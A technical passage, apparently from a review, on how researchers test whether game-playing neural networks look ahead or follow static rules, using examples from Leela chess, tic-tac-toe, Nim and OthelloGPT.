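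A researcher can directly test a suspected penalty in an imitation network by adding the skill vector. If this removes the penalty, the network was probably predicting that the player would miss the win. The test is even easier with Maia 3, the chess transformer examined in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, because the researcher can compare the penalty at low and high skill settings in the same position.

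### Learning from minimax or from reward

Minimax labels never rank a draw or a loss above an immediate win. They may rank another winning move above it, depending on how the programmer handles ties. On the depth-1 board, squares 3, 4 and 7 all score +1. If the target splits the probability equally among them, each gets 33%.

Many labelling programs keep only one best move. A program that checks the squares in order and changes its choice only for a higher score will pick 3, the immediate win. If it also changes its choice when scores are equal, it will pick 7, and the immediate win will get 0%. A perfect learner will then lower the probability of the immediate win on every such board, only because the labelling program used ≥ instead of > to compare scores. Mishra and colleagues' answer key for their puzzles avoids this by checking for immediate wins first.

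In Dots and Boxes, correct labels can mark down a move that gains a box, for strategic reasons. Garrido Merchán combined a ranked set of rules with a table of exceptions for positions where the rules fail. Tic-tac-toe needed exceptions in 80 of its 4,520 unfinished positions (1.8%), while Dots and Boxes on a two-by-two grid needed them in 556 of 4,095 (13.6%). Garrido Merchán attributes the larger number to positions in which a player should decline a box. A network trained on those labels should penalise taking the box there, but it could have learned the exceptions as static rules, with all the lookahead done by the program that produced the labels.

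In self-play, the network plays against itself and training reinforces moves that lead to wins. If a win at any time earns +1, the three winning squares are equally good. A network that always plays square 4 and then completes the fork gets the same reward as one that plays square 3, so the reward creates no pressure to remove a penalty on 3. If the reward is instead discounted by 0.9 per ply, a win two plies later is worth 0.81 of an immediate one, so a perfect learner plays 3.

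*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning on language models that play tic-tac-toe, and the details of the reward matter there in the same way.

Many self-play systems do not train the move probabilities on reward directly. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores lines of play from the current position and counts how often it tries each move. *MicroZero*, a tic-tac-toe program with only 7,626 parameters, trains its move probabilities to match these visit counts, and trains a separate output to predict whether the game ends in a win, draw or loss. Leela uses the same general method. At each step, its search picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

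$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result found after the move, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gave it beforehand, $N(a)$ is the number of visits so far, and $c$ controls how much the search explores.

If several moves have the same $Q$, the search balances $P(a)$ against $1 + N(a)$, so the visits end up roughly proportional to the network's probabilities. For example, if a network gives square 3 a probability of 10% and squares 4 and 7 45% each, further visits tend towards those proportions once the search has found that all three win. The target can therefore preserve an arbitrary penalty from earlier in training. In practice, the immediate win has some advantage, because the search scores a finished game exactly, while the average for a fork includes lines in which X fails to complete it. Leela can also add a small bonus for shorter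 wins.

For networks trained on minimax labels or self-play, the most informative comparison is between the winning move and moves that do not win. A network may prefer one winning move over another because of a tie-breaking rule or chance, but the training target can't explain a preference for a move that gives up the win.

### Forgotten puzzles in Leela

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compared Leela's output with its training target in positions the paper calls forgotten puzzles. In these positions there is a forced win, and at least one middle layer ranks the correct move first, but the final output does not.

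The researchers used the logit lens, which is harder to apply to Leela than to most language models because Leela rescales the residual stream after every attention and MLP block. For each layer, they set the output of all later blocks to zero but kept the rescaling, and passed the result through the normal output step. This produced one player per layer, and they ran a tournament between these players. The layer 5 player had a rating of about 990, layer 10 about 1,080, layer 13 about 1,670 and the full network about 2,270.

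A player rated 1,000 sometimes finds a good move by luck, and with more than a dozen layers, at least one will often do the same. The researchers therefore built a stricter set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They kept puzzles that are hard to solve by simple heuristics, and required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves were on the board. In these puzzles, Leela misses the first move but finds the rest of the combination once that move is played. For comparison, they used 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

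In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line. Leela's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Just under half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The paper describes some of the solutions as immediate checkmates, but a mate in two ends the game at ply 3. The suppressed move forces a win but does not itself end the game, so finding it requires lookahead or a pattern that replaces lookahead.

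The researchers then repeated the original Leela lookahead experiments on these puzzles. Patching the square where the player's second move (ply 3) would land had an unusually large effect on the score of the correct first move. A probe identified the ply-3 move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one attention head, a single connection carries information from the ply-3 square to the square of the first move. Cutting this connection in one mate-in-two puzzle reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

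These results show that information about later moves affected the output, but they don't show that every middle-layer solution came from lookahead. Patching indicated lookahead in 85.9% of the puzzles tested. Among those in which the second-to-last layer also ranked the correct move first, cutting the connection removed that move from first place in 29.9%. Cutting all the other connections in the same head did so in 9.8%. When the researchers also cut a similar connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%. They call these rates lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. Static rules could have produced some of the remaining solutions.

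The suppression happens very late in the network. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still in first place after the last attention block, so the final MLP block must have displaced it. Someone who examined only that block would see it demote moves that lead to a forced win. Because the network has demonstrated lookahead, they could easily conclude that the lookahead was responsible.

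The paper instead attributes the suppression to a learned preference for safe play. To measure this preference, the researchers used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a feature that its move probabilities would produce:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

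Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is layer $\ell$'s probability for move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the feature. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the last layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers used steering to test whether this shift caused the suppression. They calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. They chose the feature, layer and strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles outside that set. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of those forgotten puzzles. On the general set, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519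 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions helped much less.

A simpler explanation is that steering makes Leela play aggressively, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and checks. This is supported by the fact that the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. The researchers checked how well each feature distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that distinguished them more clearly also tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related features worked better than this relationship predicted. Steering as early as layer 2 also recovered many forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer, which supports the view that the intervention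 weakens a late override. But the paper does not identify the neurons that implement the preference, and its causal tests cover only one network, although other Leela networks also forget puzzles.

The training target could still have caused the penalty. Leela learns to match the visit counts of a search, and that search might also have given the sacrifices few visits. To check, the researchers ran the self-play search with its original settings on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network's final output gave the correct move an average probability of only 16.9%. The gap between these averages is about 4.2 in log-odds, so the target explains none of the penalty.

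The paper notes that these positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network had to generalise from more ordinary ones. A preference for safety in the late layers can reduce the overall loss and still be wrong in these positions. The last layer lowered the cross-entropy from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved puzzles and raised it from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten ones. These changes are almost equal in size, so the last layer reduces the average loss as long as positions like the solved puzzles are more common. The researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right, which exaggerates the contrast, but the figures show how training can favour a preference that hides correct solutions.

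Leela's separate prediction of the game's result complicates the claim that the network had already solved these puzzles. On average, it gave the player a 21.6% chance of winning from the puzzle position and 75.6% after the correct move. The paper says the first figure is low because this output predicts results under Leela's own play, which usually misses the solution. The figures also fit a weaker reading, in which the network represents the later moves without fully encoding that they win.

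On either reading, lookahead raised the correct move and the late layers lowered it. When the researchers let Leela use its external search, evaluating eight positions recovered 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and evaluating 2,048 recovered 99.1%. If the penalty came from seeing further ahead, it should have persisted under deeper search, but it almost disappeared.

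## Testing play on positions that separate one step from several

When the training target does not explain a penalty on winning moves, the next step is to test how the network plays. A player who looks two plies ahead makes different mistakes from one who looks four plies ahead, so researchers can choose positions that expose those mistakes. Bad moves in these positions can rule out reliable lookahead to a given depth, but good moves are weaker evidence because static rules and memorised answers can also produce them.

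### Choosing the positions

The test needs reference players of known depth. The depth-$d$ player searches exactly $d$ plies, scores unfinished games as draws, and chooses at random among the moves with the highest score. A program can run these players on all 4,520 unfinished tic-tac-toe positions. It puts a position in group $d$ if the depth-$d$ player is the shallowest one that always chooses an optimal move there, and discards positions in which every legal move is equally good.

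The four boards used earlier to illustrate depths 1 to 4 each fall into a different group. The table lists the squares each player would choose from.

| Board | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Random player is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 3 | 3 | 3, 4, 7 | 3, 4, 7 | 20% or 60% |
| Block | any of 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 20% |
| Fork | any of 5 | any of 5 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 40% |
| Avoid a fork | any of 6 | any of 6 | any of 6 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 67% |

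The random player gets two scores on the win board, one counting only the immediate win and one also counting the two forks. A network that always plays 4 scores 0% if only immediate wins count and 100% if any forced win counts. A study of suppressed wins should report both scores.

On the fork board, a depth-2 player does no better than chance. In other positions from the same group it may rule out a move or two, so the researcher should run the depth-2 player on the whole group and use its actual score as the baseline for depth 3.

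### Correcting for chance

Raw accuracy is hard to compare between groups, because guessing works better in some than in others. If $a$ is the network's accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of a player who picks legal moves at random, a chance-corrected score is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Skill is 0% for random play and 100% for perfect play. A network that is right 80% of the time has a skill of 75% on boards like the block board but only 40% on boards like the last one.

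Correcting for chance reversed a result in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, in which Nagar and Tan trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Their best model chose a best move in 83.1% of positions with one or two legal moves, and in 63.6% of positions with five or more. Random play would have been right 76.0% of the time on the nearly full boards and 39.2% on the open ones. Corrected for this, the model's score was about 30% on the nearly full boards and 40% on the open ones.

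Skill can also be negative. A network that penalises its own immediate wins could score below zero on group 1 and well above zero on groups 2 and 3. Too little lookahead can't explain that combination, because any search deep enough to find a block or a fork also finds a win at ply 1.

### Holding out whole symmetry classes

A test position that was not in the training data may still be a rotation or reflection of one that was. Tic-tac-toe's positions fall into 765 classes under these symmetries, and 612 of the classes have the full eight members. If 80% of positions go into training at random, the chance that a test position from one of these larger classes has no rotation or reflection in training is $0.2^7$, or about 1 in 78,000. Nagar and Tan confirmed that every one of their 549 randomly chosen test positions had at least one rotation or reflection in the training set.

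To get truly new positions, the researcher has to assign each whole class to either training or testing. When Nagar and Tan did this, their best model chose a best move in 72.9% of training positions and 71.9% of held-out ones. The model had therefore not simply memorised an answer for each board. But a rule such as "block any line with two opposing marks" works just as well on new classes, so the result doesn't distinguish static rules from lookahead. A stricter hold-out would remove every training position that contains a particular pattern.

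Mirror-image boards also test consistency, because a player who applies the same procedure to both should choose mirror-image moves. The model did so for 56.7% of 1,484 pairs from classes in its training data, and for 57.7% of 653 pairs from held-out classes. Some mismatches are harmless, because a position can have several best moves. But when Nagar and Tan kept only pairs with a single best move on each board, the figures rose only to 60.0% and 62.7%.

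They conclude that the model does not use symmetry. The numbers do rule out exact minimax, and also any set of rules that treats all lines alike. They are consistent with rules learned separately for different squares, such as 24 blocking neurons of unequal strength. But the model's moves agree across orientations more often than they would if it handled each orientation independently. It finds a unique best move about 62% of the time, so independent attempts would both succeed in only about 39% of pairs, and matching mistakes would add a few percentage points to the agreement rate. Either some positions are easier in every orientation, or the model shares part of its computation between orientations.

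Language models can also be tested on a held-out wording of the same game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises Nim, in which players take stones from piles, as a game about dimming light bulbs. Every position and move in one version has a counterpart in the other. Nagar and Tan made a smaller change, replacing a verbal description of the board with a drawn grid, and their best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. Such a drop may reflect only a problem with reading the board, which a model must do before it can look ahead.

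### Fitting players of different depth to the moves

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. A more sensitive method asks which reference player best predicts what the network does, including its errors. Let $V_d(m)$ be the value that a depth-$d$ search gives move $m$, and let $\text{win}(m)$ be 1 if the move wins at once and 0 otherwise. The model of the network's play is

$$P_d(m) = \frac{e^{\beta V_d(m) + w\,\text{win}(m)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta V_d(k) + w\,\text{win}(k)}}$$

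Here $\beta$ measures how closely the network follows the search, and $w$ is any extra weight, positive or negative, that it gives an immediate win. The researcher fits both numbers for each search depth on some of the positions, then compares how well the fitted models predict the rest. A small network outputs a probability for every move, so the fit can use those probabilities instead of only the chosen moves.

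If the network suppresses its own wins, $w$ will be negative, and the effect depends on its size relative to $\beta$. With a search of at least three plies, an immediate win gets a score of $\beta + w$, a fork gets $\beta$ and a drawing move gets 0. If $w$ is between $-\beta$ and 0, the network ranks immediate wins below forks but above draws, so it delays wins without giving them up. If $w$ is below $-\beta$, it ranks draws above immediate wins, which no amount of lookahead would justify.

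Suppose a network chooses one of the two forks in 70 of 100 positions like the fork board, and splits the other 30 choices evenly among the three drawing moves. The depth-2 model gives every move a probability of 20%, for an average loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61. The depth-3 model fits best with $\beta = 1.25$, which gives each fork 35% and each other move 10%, for an average loss of 1.43. Over 100 positions, the observed moves are almost a hundred million times more likely under the depth-3 model than under the depth-2 model.

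This result is equally strong evidence for three plies of lookahead and for a static rule that adds 1.25 to the logit of any square where a mark would create a fork, because the two give exactly the same probabilities. The comparison therefore has to include static-rule models, and it can distinguish them from search models only on positions where the two predict different moves.

The fitting procedure also needs testing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, generated artificial moves from each of their two main candidate models and tested whether the procedure could identify which one had produced them. It succeeded in both directions for 12 of the 13 language models. The exception was the language model with the fewest recorded turns, 211. A researcher with a few dozen test positions may be unable to distinguish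 depths.

### Perfect play without lookahead

Garrido Merchán's tests of search-free networks, whose weights a language model wrote, show how well a network can play using static rules. The tic-tac-toe network, which has 15,781 weights and biases, ranks its rules in the order win, block, fork, block a fork, centre, opposite corner, any corner, side, and adds 80 stored exceptions. Garrido Merchán checked it against every possible sequence of replies, and it never lost, whether it moved first or second.

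A network can therefore play tic-tac-toe perfectly without looking ahead. Even without the exceptions, the rules suffice in about 98% of positions, so a random sample of 100 would include only about two of the useful test positions, where the rules fail. Dots and Boxes has more of these positions, since its rules needed 556 exceptions.

The number of exceptions depends on the rules as well as the game. Another language model, working independently from the same brief, wrote a Dots and Boxes network that needed only 367 exceptions. A trained network may have learned better rules than either of these written networks use, so solving the exceptions on one list does not show that it looks ahead.

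Garrido Merchán extends the argument to long plans with chess endgames. In the ending of king and rook against king, mate from the hardest positions takes 16 moves by the stronger side, or 31 plies, with best play. Two networks without lookahead, each choosing its move in a single forward pass, had results at opposite extremes. The first, a rule-based network, delivered 84.9% of available mates in one, but only 6.99% of its moves across all positions brought mate closer, and it finished 0.57% of games against the toughest defence. The second stored the distance to mate for every position and forced mate from all 175,168 of them.

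Such a table grows in proportion to the number of positions, so it becomes implausible in larger games. On the standard Connect Four board, a rule-based network won more than 99% of its games against random play but lost all 800 against a four-ply search. The matching Othello network also beat random play easily but lost all 800 games against a three-ply search. Other language models' networks did somewhat better. One Connect Four network won about 27% of its games against a four-ply search, and one Othello network won about 33%. Static rules can therefore sometimes beat a shallow search program.

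### Nim and the partly learned rule

A network can also learn a rule that is only partly right, which makes its play look like lookahead of limited depth. Nim is good for studying this because its optimal strategy is a short formula. In one version, players take one, two or three stones from a single pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The optimal strategy is to leave a multiple of four, while a coarser rule is to leave any even number. Averaged over the winning positions, following the coarser rule gives the right move 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random play, so its chance-corrected skill is 50%.

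A depth-3 search could match the even-number rule's average on a suitable mixture of positions, but the search plays perfectly with up to seven stones and guesses with large piles, while the rule works about as well on large piles as on small ones. Plotting skill against the number of plies left in the game would distinguish the two.

In *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* (2026), Villani, Daniels and colleagues observed such partial rules during training. They gave models Nim problems in ordinary language and found that performance could plateau at an intermediate heuristic, a coarser version of the exact strategy. By changing the order of the training material, they could implant a particular heuristic or help the model get past it. A plateau in a trained network may therefore reflect the order of its training examples rather than a limit on how far it can look ahead.

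Poor play at Nim is also weak evidence of a general inability to plan. With several piles and no limit on how many stones a player takes from one of them, the optimal strategy depends on whether certain binary digits add up to odd or even numbers, which is hard for networks to learn. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a self-play system that struggled with five piles. When they gave each player separate piles, which removes the odd-or-even calculation, the same system quickly mastered the game. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) reports that the self-play method did worse as the Nim boards grew. Yet Garrido Merchán's hand-written network for three piles plays perfectly without search, because its weights contain the formula.

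### What reinforcement learning changed in small language models

Nagar and Tan scored their models' moves and also examined what changed inside the models during training. They used three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and rewarded them for giving a legal move, using the right format and choosing the best move. The labels came from a complete minimax search that values a win at 10 minus the number of plies it takes. On the win board, only the immediate win at square 3 counts as best, so these labels would not teach a model to delay a win.

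The best model recognised finished games 97.8% of the time at the first saved checkpoint, while its skill at choosing moves in unfinished games grew only gradually. Nagar and Tan take this as a sign that training strengthened the use of cues already visible in the prompt, since detecting a completed line requires no lookahead. The early success shows that the model can read lines, but the slower improvement in choosing moves is less informative because both static rules and search could take a long time to learn.

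They then trained probes on the model's activations just before it began its answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 1.00 at identifying whose turn it was and the stage of the game, before and after the reinforcement learning. For the strategic situation, meaning whether the player had a forced win, had to block or was heading for a draw, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. More flexible probes scored about 0.75 and 0.73. Scores for shuffled labels never exceeded 0.56 in a related test, so the activations contained some strategic information, but training had not made it easier to extract.

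A second analysis used a sparse autoencoder to find which properties of the board best separated the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a middle layer, separation by stage of the game became about 8.5 times stronger during training, while separation by strategic situation roughly doubled but remained weak.

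Nagar and Tan conclude that forks and threats are only weakly represented, but their measurements have two gaps that matter for lookahead. The label "forced win" covers both immediate wins and forks, so the probe score can't show how well the model represents forks alone. The probes also read only one token position, before the model had written any reasoning, in 11 of its 28 layers. They would not have detected a fork that the model worked out later or stored at another token.

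They also tested a different part of the argument by intervening on the model's activations. In one experiment, they built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the location of one opposing mark but had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other. At layer 25, the model then chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. When the activations came from an unrelated board, the model chose that board's move in only 12 cases. Replacements at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

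This is evidence that, by layer 25, the answer position carries board-specific information that determines the move. Earlier layers could still have computed the move at other token positions, with attention moving it to the answer position afterwards, so the result does not show that the model selects the move that late. Because the researchers copied all the activations at the answer position together, the effect might come from a representation of a fork, a threat or simply the name of the chosen square.

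In another experiment, the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that separates X's turn from O's. The model never switched from one player's move symbols to the other's, which supports their claim that this direction does not drive the move by itself. They did not run the same kind of test for the stage of the game, the property that had become more prominent. The claim that the models improved by relying more on such cues therefore rests on correlations. None of the interventions tested whether the models use forks, threats or later positions.

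### Written search and the move that follows

Many language models write out their reasoning before they choose a move, which gives them a second way to look ahead. A model can write down a possible reply, read it back while producing the next token and continue from there, so a long written search requires little lookahead within any one forward pass. A toy transformer that outputs its move immediately can't do this. Scores from models that write out their reasoning are therefore weak evidence of what the toy transformer computes.

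TTT-Bench, the set of puzzles by Mishra and colleagues, measures the combined result of written reasoning and internal computation. The answer to each puzzle is a win, a block or a fork, which correspond to depths 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, all from 2025 or earlier and much weaker than current models. The last column is for a game played on two joined boards.

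| Model | Win | Block | Fork | Fork, two boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 98.1 | 95.8 | 82.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.5 | 67.5 | 52.0 | 29.4 |
| EXAONE-Deep-2.4B | 78.0 | 97.8 | 53.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.6 | 18.0 | 21.3 | 11.7 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude from the low fork scores that the models struggle with long-term strategy. The scores are not corrected for chance, which matters most for the weakest model. The ordinary tic-tac-toe questions leave four or five squares empty, so when only one answer is right, a random guess succeeds 20% to 25% of the time. The drop in scores from wins to forks is consistent with limited lookahead, but also with static rules, because a rule for forks has to check more squares than a rule for wins.

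Unlike the other models, EXAONE-Deep-2.4B found more of the blocks (97.8%) than the wins (78.0%). The gap was wider in a game about forming squares, at 86.7% and 54.6%. Limited depth can't explain this, because finding a win takes less lookahead than finding a block. The pattern looks like either a penalty on the player's own wins or a habit of defending first, but which one can't be determined from the scores alone.

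A written plan can also make a lucky or meaningless choice look like foresight. Nagar and Tan give an example from their best model, which was playing O on this board.

```
 O | O | X
---+---+---
 X | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | O | X
```

The model wrote that if O took square 6, X would have to block in the centre, and that O could therefore force a win. Nagar and Tan note that the model misdescribed the board but chose an optimal move. However, X already holds the centre and can win at both 6 and 7. O loses whichever square it takes, so even a random move would have been optimal.

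Chen and colleagues tested directly whether the search a model writes out determines its move. They had language models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where a player may use any empty square. They could read the full reasoning of 14 models, and they used another language model to turn each text into a tree of the moves considered. A person also converted 140 of the texts by hand, and the two versions of each tree were 96% similar on average.

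The deepest line in these trees averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies across models. Earlier research estimated that human players search four to six plies in the same game, though it inferred the depth from their moves rather than reading it from a text. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves, searching deeper made no detectable difference to how often a model won.

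They then fitted several models of how each tree might lead to a move. The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works back by minimax. The myopic model scores only the position right after each candidate move. Both use the same scoring function, which counts features such as unblocked rows of two and three. The myopic model predicted the moves better for all 13 language models with enough data. When only one of the two predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic model on 1,236 turns and the full-tree model on 512.

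A third model mixed the two, with a number $\gamma$ setting the weight on deeper positions, from 0 for none to 1 for the full tree. The best value of $\gamma$ was close to 0 for every language model. With a more general scoring function, it was 0 for ten of them and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so the written search may have had some influence in those three.

The "myopic" model still takes the opponent into account, because its scoring function counts the opponent's rows of three. It can therefore score a block highest without considering any reply, just as a static rule can. The language models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more often.

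Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting the final statement of the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs that mentioned that move but no later moves, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

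The text about the candidate move therefore affects the choice, and once it is in place, the text about later moves adds very little. But a paragraph that names only the candidate may also contain a judgment, for example that the move looks strong, which the model reached by writing out the later moves. Restoring that paragraph would then restore the result of the search without its steps. The edits also leave each forward pass intact, so a model could still look ahead internally while ignoring the search it had written down.

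## Finding the neurons responsible and testing what they compute

A static rule and a three-ply search can produce identical move probabilities on a board, so tests of play sometimes can't distinguish them. The researcher then looks inside the network for the neurons that lower the winning move's probability, collects the boards on which they fire, and states a rule that describes those boards. The rule has to pass three tests: a comparison with the neurons' activity on every position, an ablation, and a set of edited boards on which the rule and its rival give different predictions.

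### From a suspect neuron to a rule

The network and measurements in this example are invented, but the counts of tic-tac-toe positions are exact. Suppose a one-layer transformer with 256 MLP neurons gives low scores to winning moves at square 3, the top right corner. A mark there wins immediately in 354 of the 4,520 unfinished positions.

The researcher first ranks the neurons by direct logit attribution. Each neuron's score is its contribution to the logit of square 3 minus its contribution to the logit of the best move that does not win immediately, averaged over the 354 positions. One neuron scores −0.6, and no other scores below −0.1.

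Next, the researcher collects the boards on which this neuron fires. This requires a cut-off, because many neurons are slightly active much of the time. In some of their OthelloGPT experiments, Singh and colleagues counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a tenth of its maximum. With that cut-off, the invented neuron fires on 120 boards.

A natural first guess is that the neuron fires whenever a mark on 3 would win. We can measure how well this rule fits by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of positions satisfying the rule on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the rule covers. Suppose the neuron fires on 108 of the 354 positions where 3 wins, and these make up 90% of its firings. The rule then has 31% precision and 90% recall.

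All 108 boards turn out to have the player's marks on squares 1 and 2. The narrower rule "the player holds 1 and 2, and 3 is empty" applies to 111 positions. Its precision is 97%, and its recall is still 90%. The F1 score, which combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

rises from 0.46 to 0.94.

If the opponent already holds 3 on the other 12 boards where the neuron fires, the penalty on the win may be the side effect described earlier, which comes from learning legal moves.

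The researcher then ablates the neuron by replacing its activation with the average activation. This raises the logit of square 3, relative to the best alternative, by 1.7 on the 111 boards that fit the rule and by 0.05 on the 243 boards where 3 wins only along another line. Ablating random neurons that fire about as often changes it by less than 0.1. The neuron therefore causes the penalty on one kind of win, but the ablation doesn't show why the neuron fires.

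Many studies describe a component by the boards on which it fires most strongly, which can produce a rule that is too narrow. Suppose the invented neuron is slightly more active when the opponent holds the centre, so that the opponent holds it on all of the neuron's top 20 boards. Someone who looked only at those boards might add "the opponent holds the centre" to the rule. That condition holds on only 58 of the 111 boards, so recall would fall below 50%.

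*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) illustrates each feature in its case studies with the two positions that activate it most. A feature here is a pattern of activity that a second model extracts from the network. In one case, the opponent's queen and rook threaten checkmate on h7, and the network blocks with a knight. Two strong examples can suggest what a feature detects, but not how often it fires for other reasons. The threat is also already on the board, so a rule that uses only the current position could find the block.

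### Editing the board so that the explanations disagree

A static threat neuron depends only on threats on the current board, while a lookahead component must also respond to threats that would exist only after a move nobody has made yet. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs boards with the same current threats but different later ones.

Suppose the rival explanation is that the invented neuron suppresses the winning move at 3 because the network has found a slower win. On these three boards, it is X's turn and X can win by playing at 3.

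```
 Board A            Board B            Board C

  X | X | 3          X | X | 3          X | X | 3
 ---+---+---        ---+---+---        ---+---+---
  4 | O | 6          O | O | 6          4 | 5 | O
 ---+---+---        ---+---+---        ---+---+---
  7 | 8 | O          7 | 8 | 9          7 | 8 | O
```

On board A, X can decline the win and still force one later. Playing 4 would add a threat at 7 to the existing one at 3, and O could not block both. On board B, O's mark on 4 blocks the left column and creates a threat at 6, so X can at best draw if it declines the win. On board C, the left column is open again, but O also threatens to win at 3, so X loses unless it plays there.

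| Explanation | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rule: 1 and 2 held, 3 empty | fires | fires | fires |
| Static rule that also needs 4 and 7 empty | fires | silent | fires |
| Lookahead to a slower win | fires | silent | silent |
| Invented activation | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The invented neuron fires equally on all three boards, as the first rule predicts. Board C is needed because a neuron that detects the fork as a pattern would respond to boards A and B as a lookahead neuron would. All three boards have the same number of marks, so the effect of a threat is not confused with that of how far the game has gone.

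A second test uses a board with no current threats, with X on 1 and 8, O on 4 and 9, and X to move. X's only winning move is 2, which would create threats at 3 and 5. The hand-built threat neuron for the top row does not activate here, but a component that represents X's move to 2 and the resulting threat at 3 should. Moving O's mark from 4 to 5 makes 2 a mistake, because O answers at 3 and threatens both 6 and 7. A component that was responding to X's planned move to 2 should then stop activating.

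No set of edited boards can exclude every static rule. The current board determines the outcome of each possible line of play, so a long enough rule can reproduce the results of any search. But the tests exclude short rules, and the evidence for lookahead grows stronger as the shortest rule consistent with the results becomes longer and more contrived.

Editing the board is harder when the network's input is a list of moves, because the researcher has to find another legal game that reaches the edited position. The new game may also change what the network infers about the players.

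### One OthelloGPT neuron in detail

OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves from random games, so its training never rewarded good play. This makes it useful for studying how a trained transformer implements static rules. The 2024 forum study *othellogpt learned a bag of heuristics* concluded that the network probably computes the board state by combining many independent local rules, though it could not exclude the possibility that a single compact algorithm also contributes.

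The study's main example was L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1 (the eight layers are numbered from 0). A linked note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes the full investigation, which started from one move in one game. After layer 0, the network did not clearly represent whether the piece on C4 belonged to the player to move, but after layer 1 it correctly represented the piece as the opponent's.

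Attribution traced most of the change to layer 1's MLP block, and about 37% of it to the neuron L1N421. This neuron's output marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. About 60% of its activation came from signals that a player had just taken A4, the square at the end of that line. The first rule was therefore "if A4 was just played, mark the line next to it as the opponent's". This rule accounted for 20% to 25% of the network's change on C4.

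The investigator then checked the rule on 50 games and found 13 in which B4 or C4 should not have become the opponent's. In six of these, one of the squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, both were occupied but at least one belonged to the player to move. The neuron fired anyway, pushing the network towards the wrong answer, which the network usually corrected by layer 3 or 4. The refined rule was that L1N421 fires when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are both occupied.

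Another neuron, L0N377, enforces the condition on B4. It fired in exactly the five games where A4 was played before B4, and its signal to L1N421 was strong enough to cancel the signal from the move at A4. Three attention heads keep L0N377 from firing when B4 appears earlier in the game. The note did not trace how the network checks C4.

This thoroughly describes when one neuron fires and which inputs control it, but the evidence comes from attribution and from matching activity to games, without an ablation of L1N421. The seven errors also show that looking at a single layer can mislead. Someone who examined only the later correction would see components lowering a belief and might look for a strategic reason, when the components were correcting the output of a crude rule.

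### Neurons that suppress legal moves

The same 2024 study found neurons that suppress correct moves. An Othello move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one the player already has on the board. Across 60,000 board states, 610 neurons in the second half of the network matched groups of such patterns with an F1 score above 0.99.

Ablating one of these pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move its patterns made legal, by an average of 1.5%. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised that probability by an average of 15%. The last-layer neurons therefore detect that a move is legal and then lower its score.

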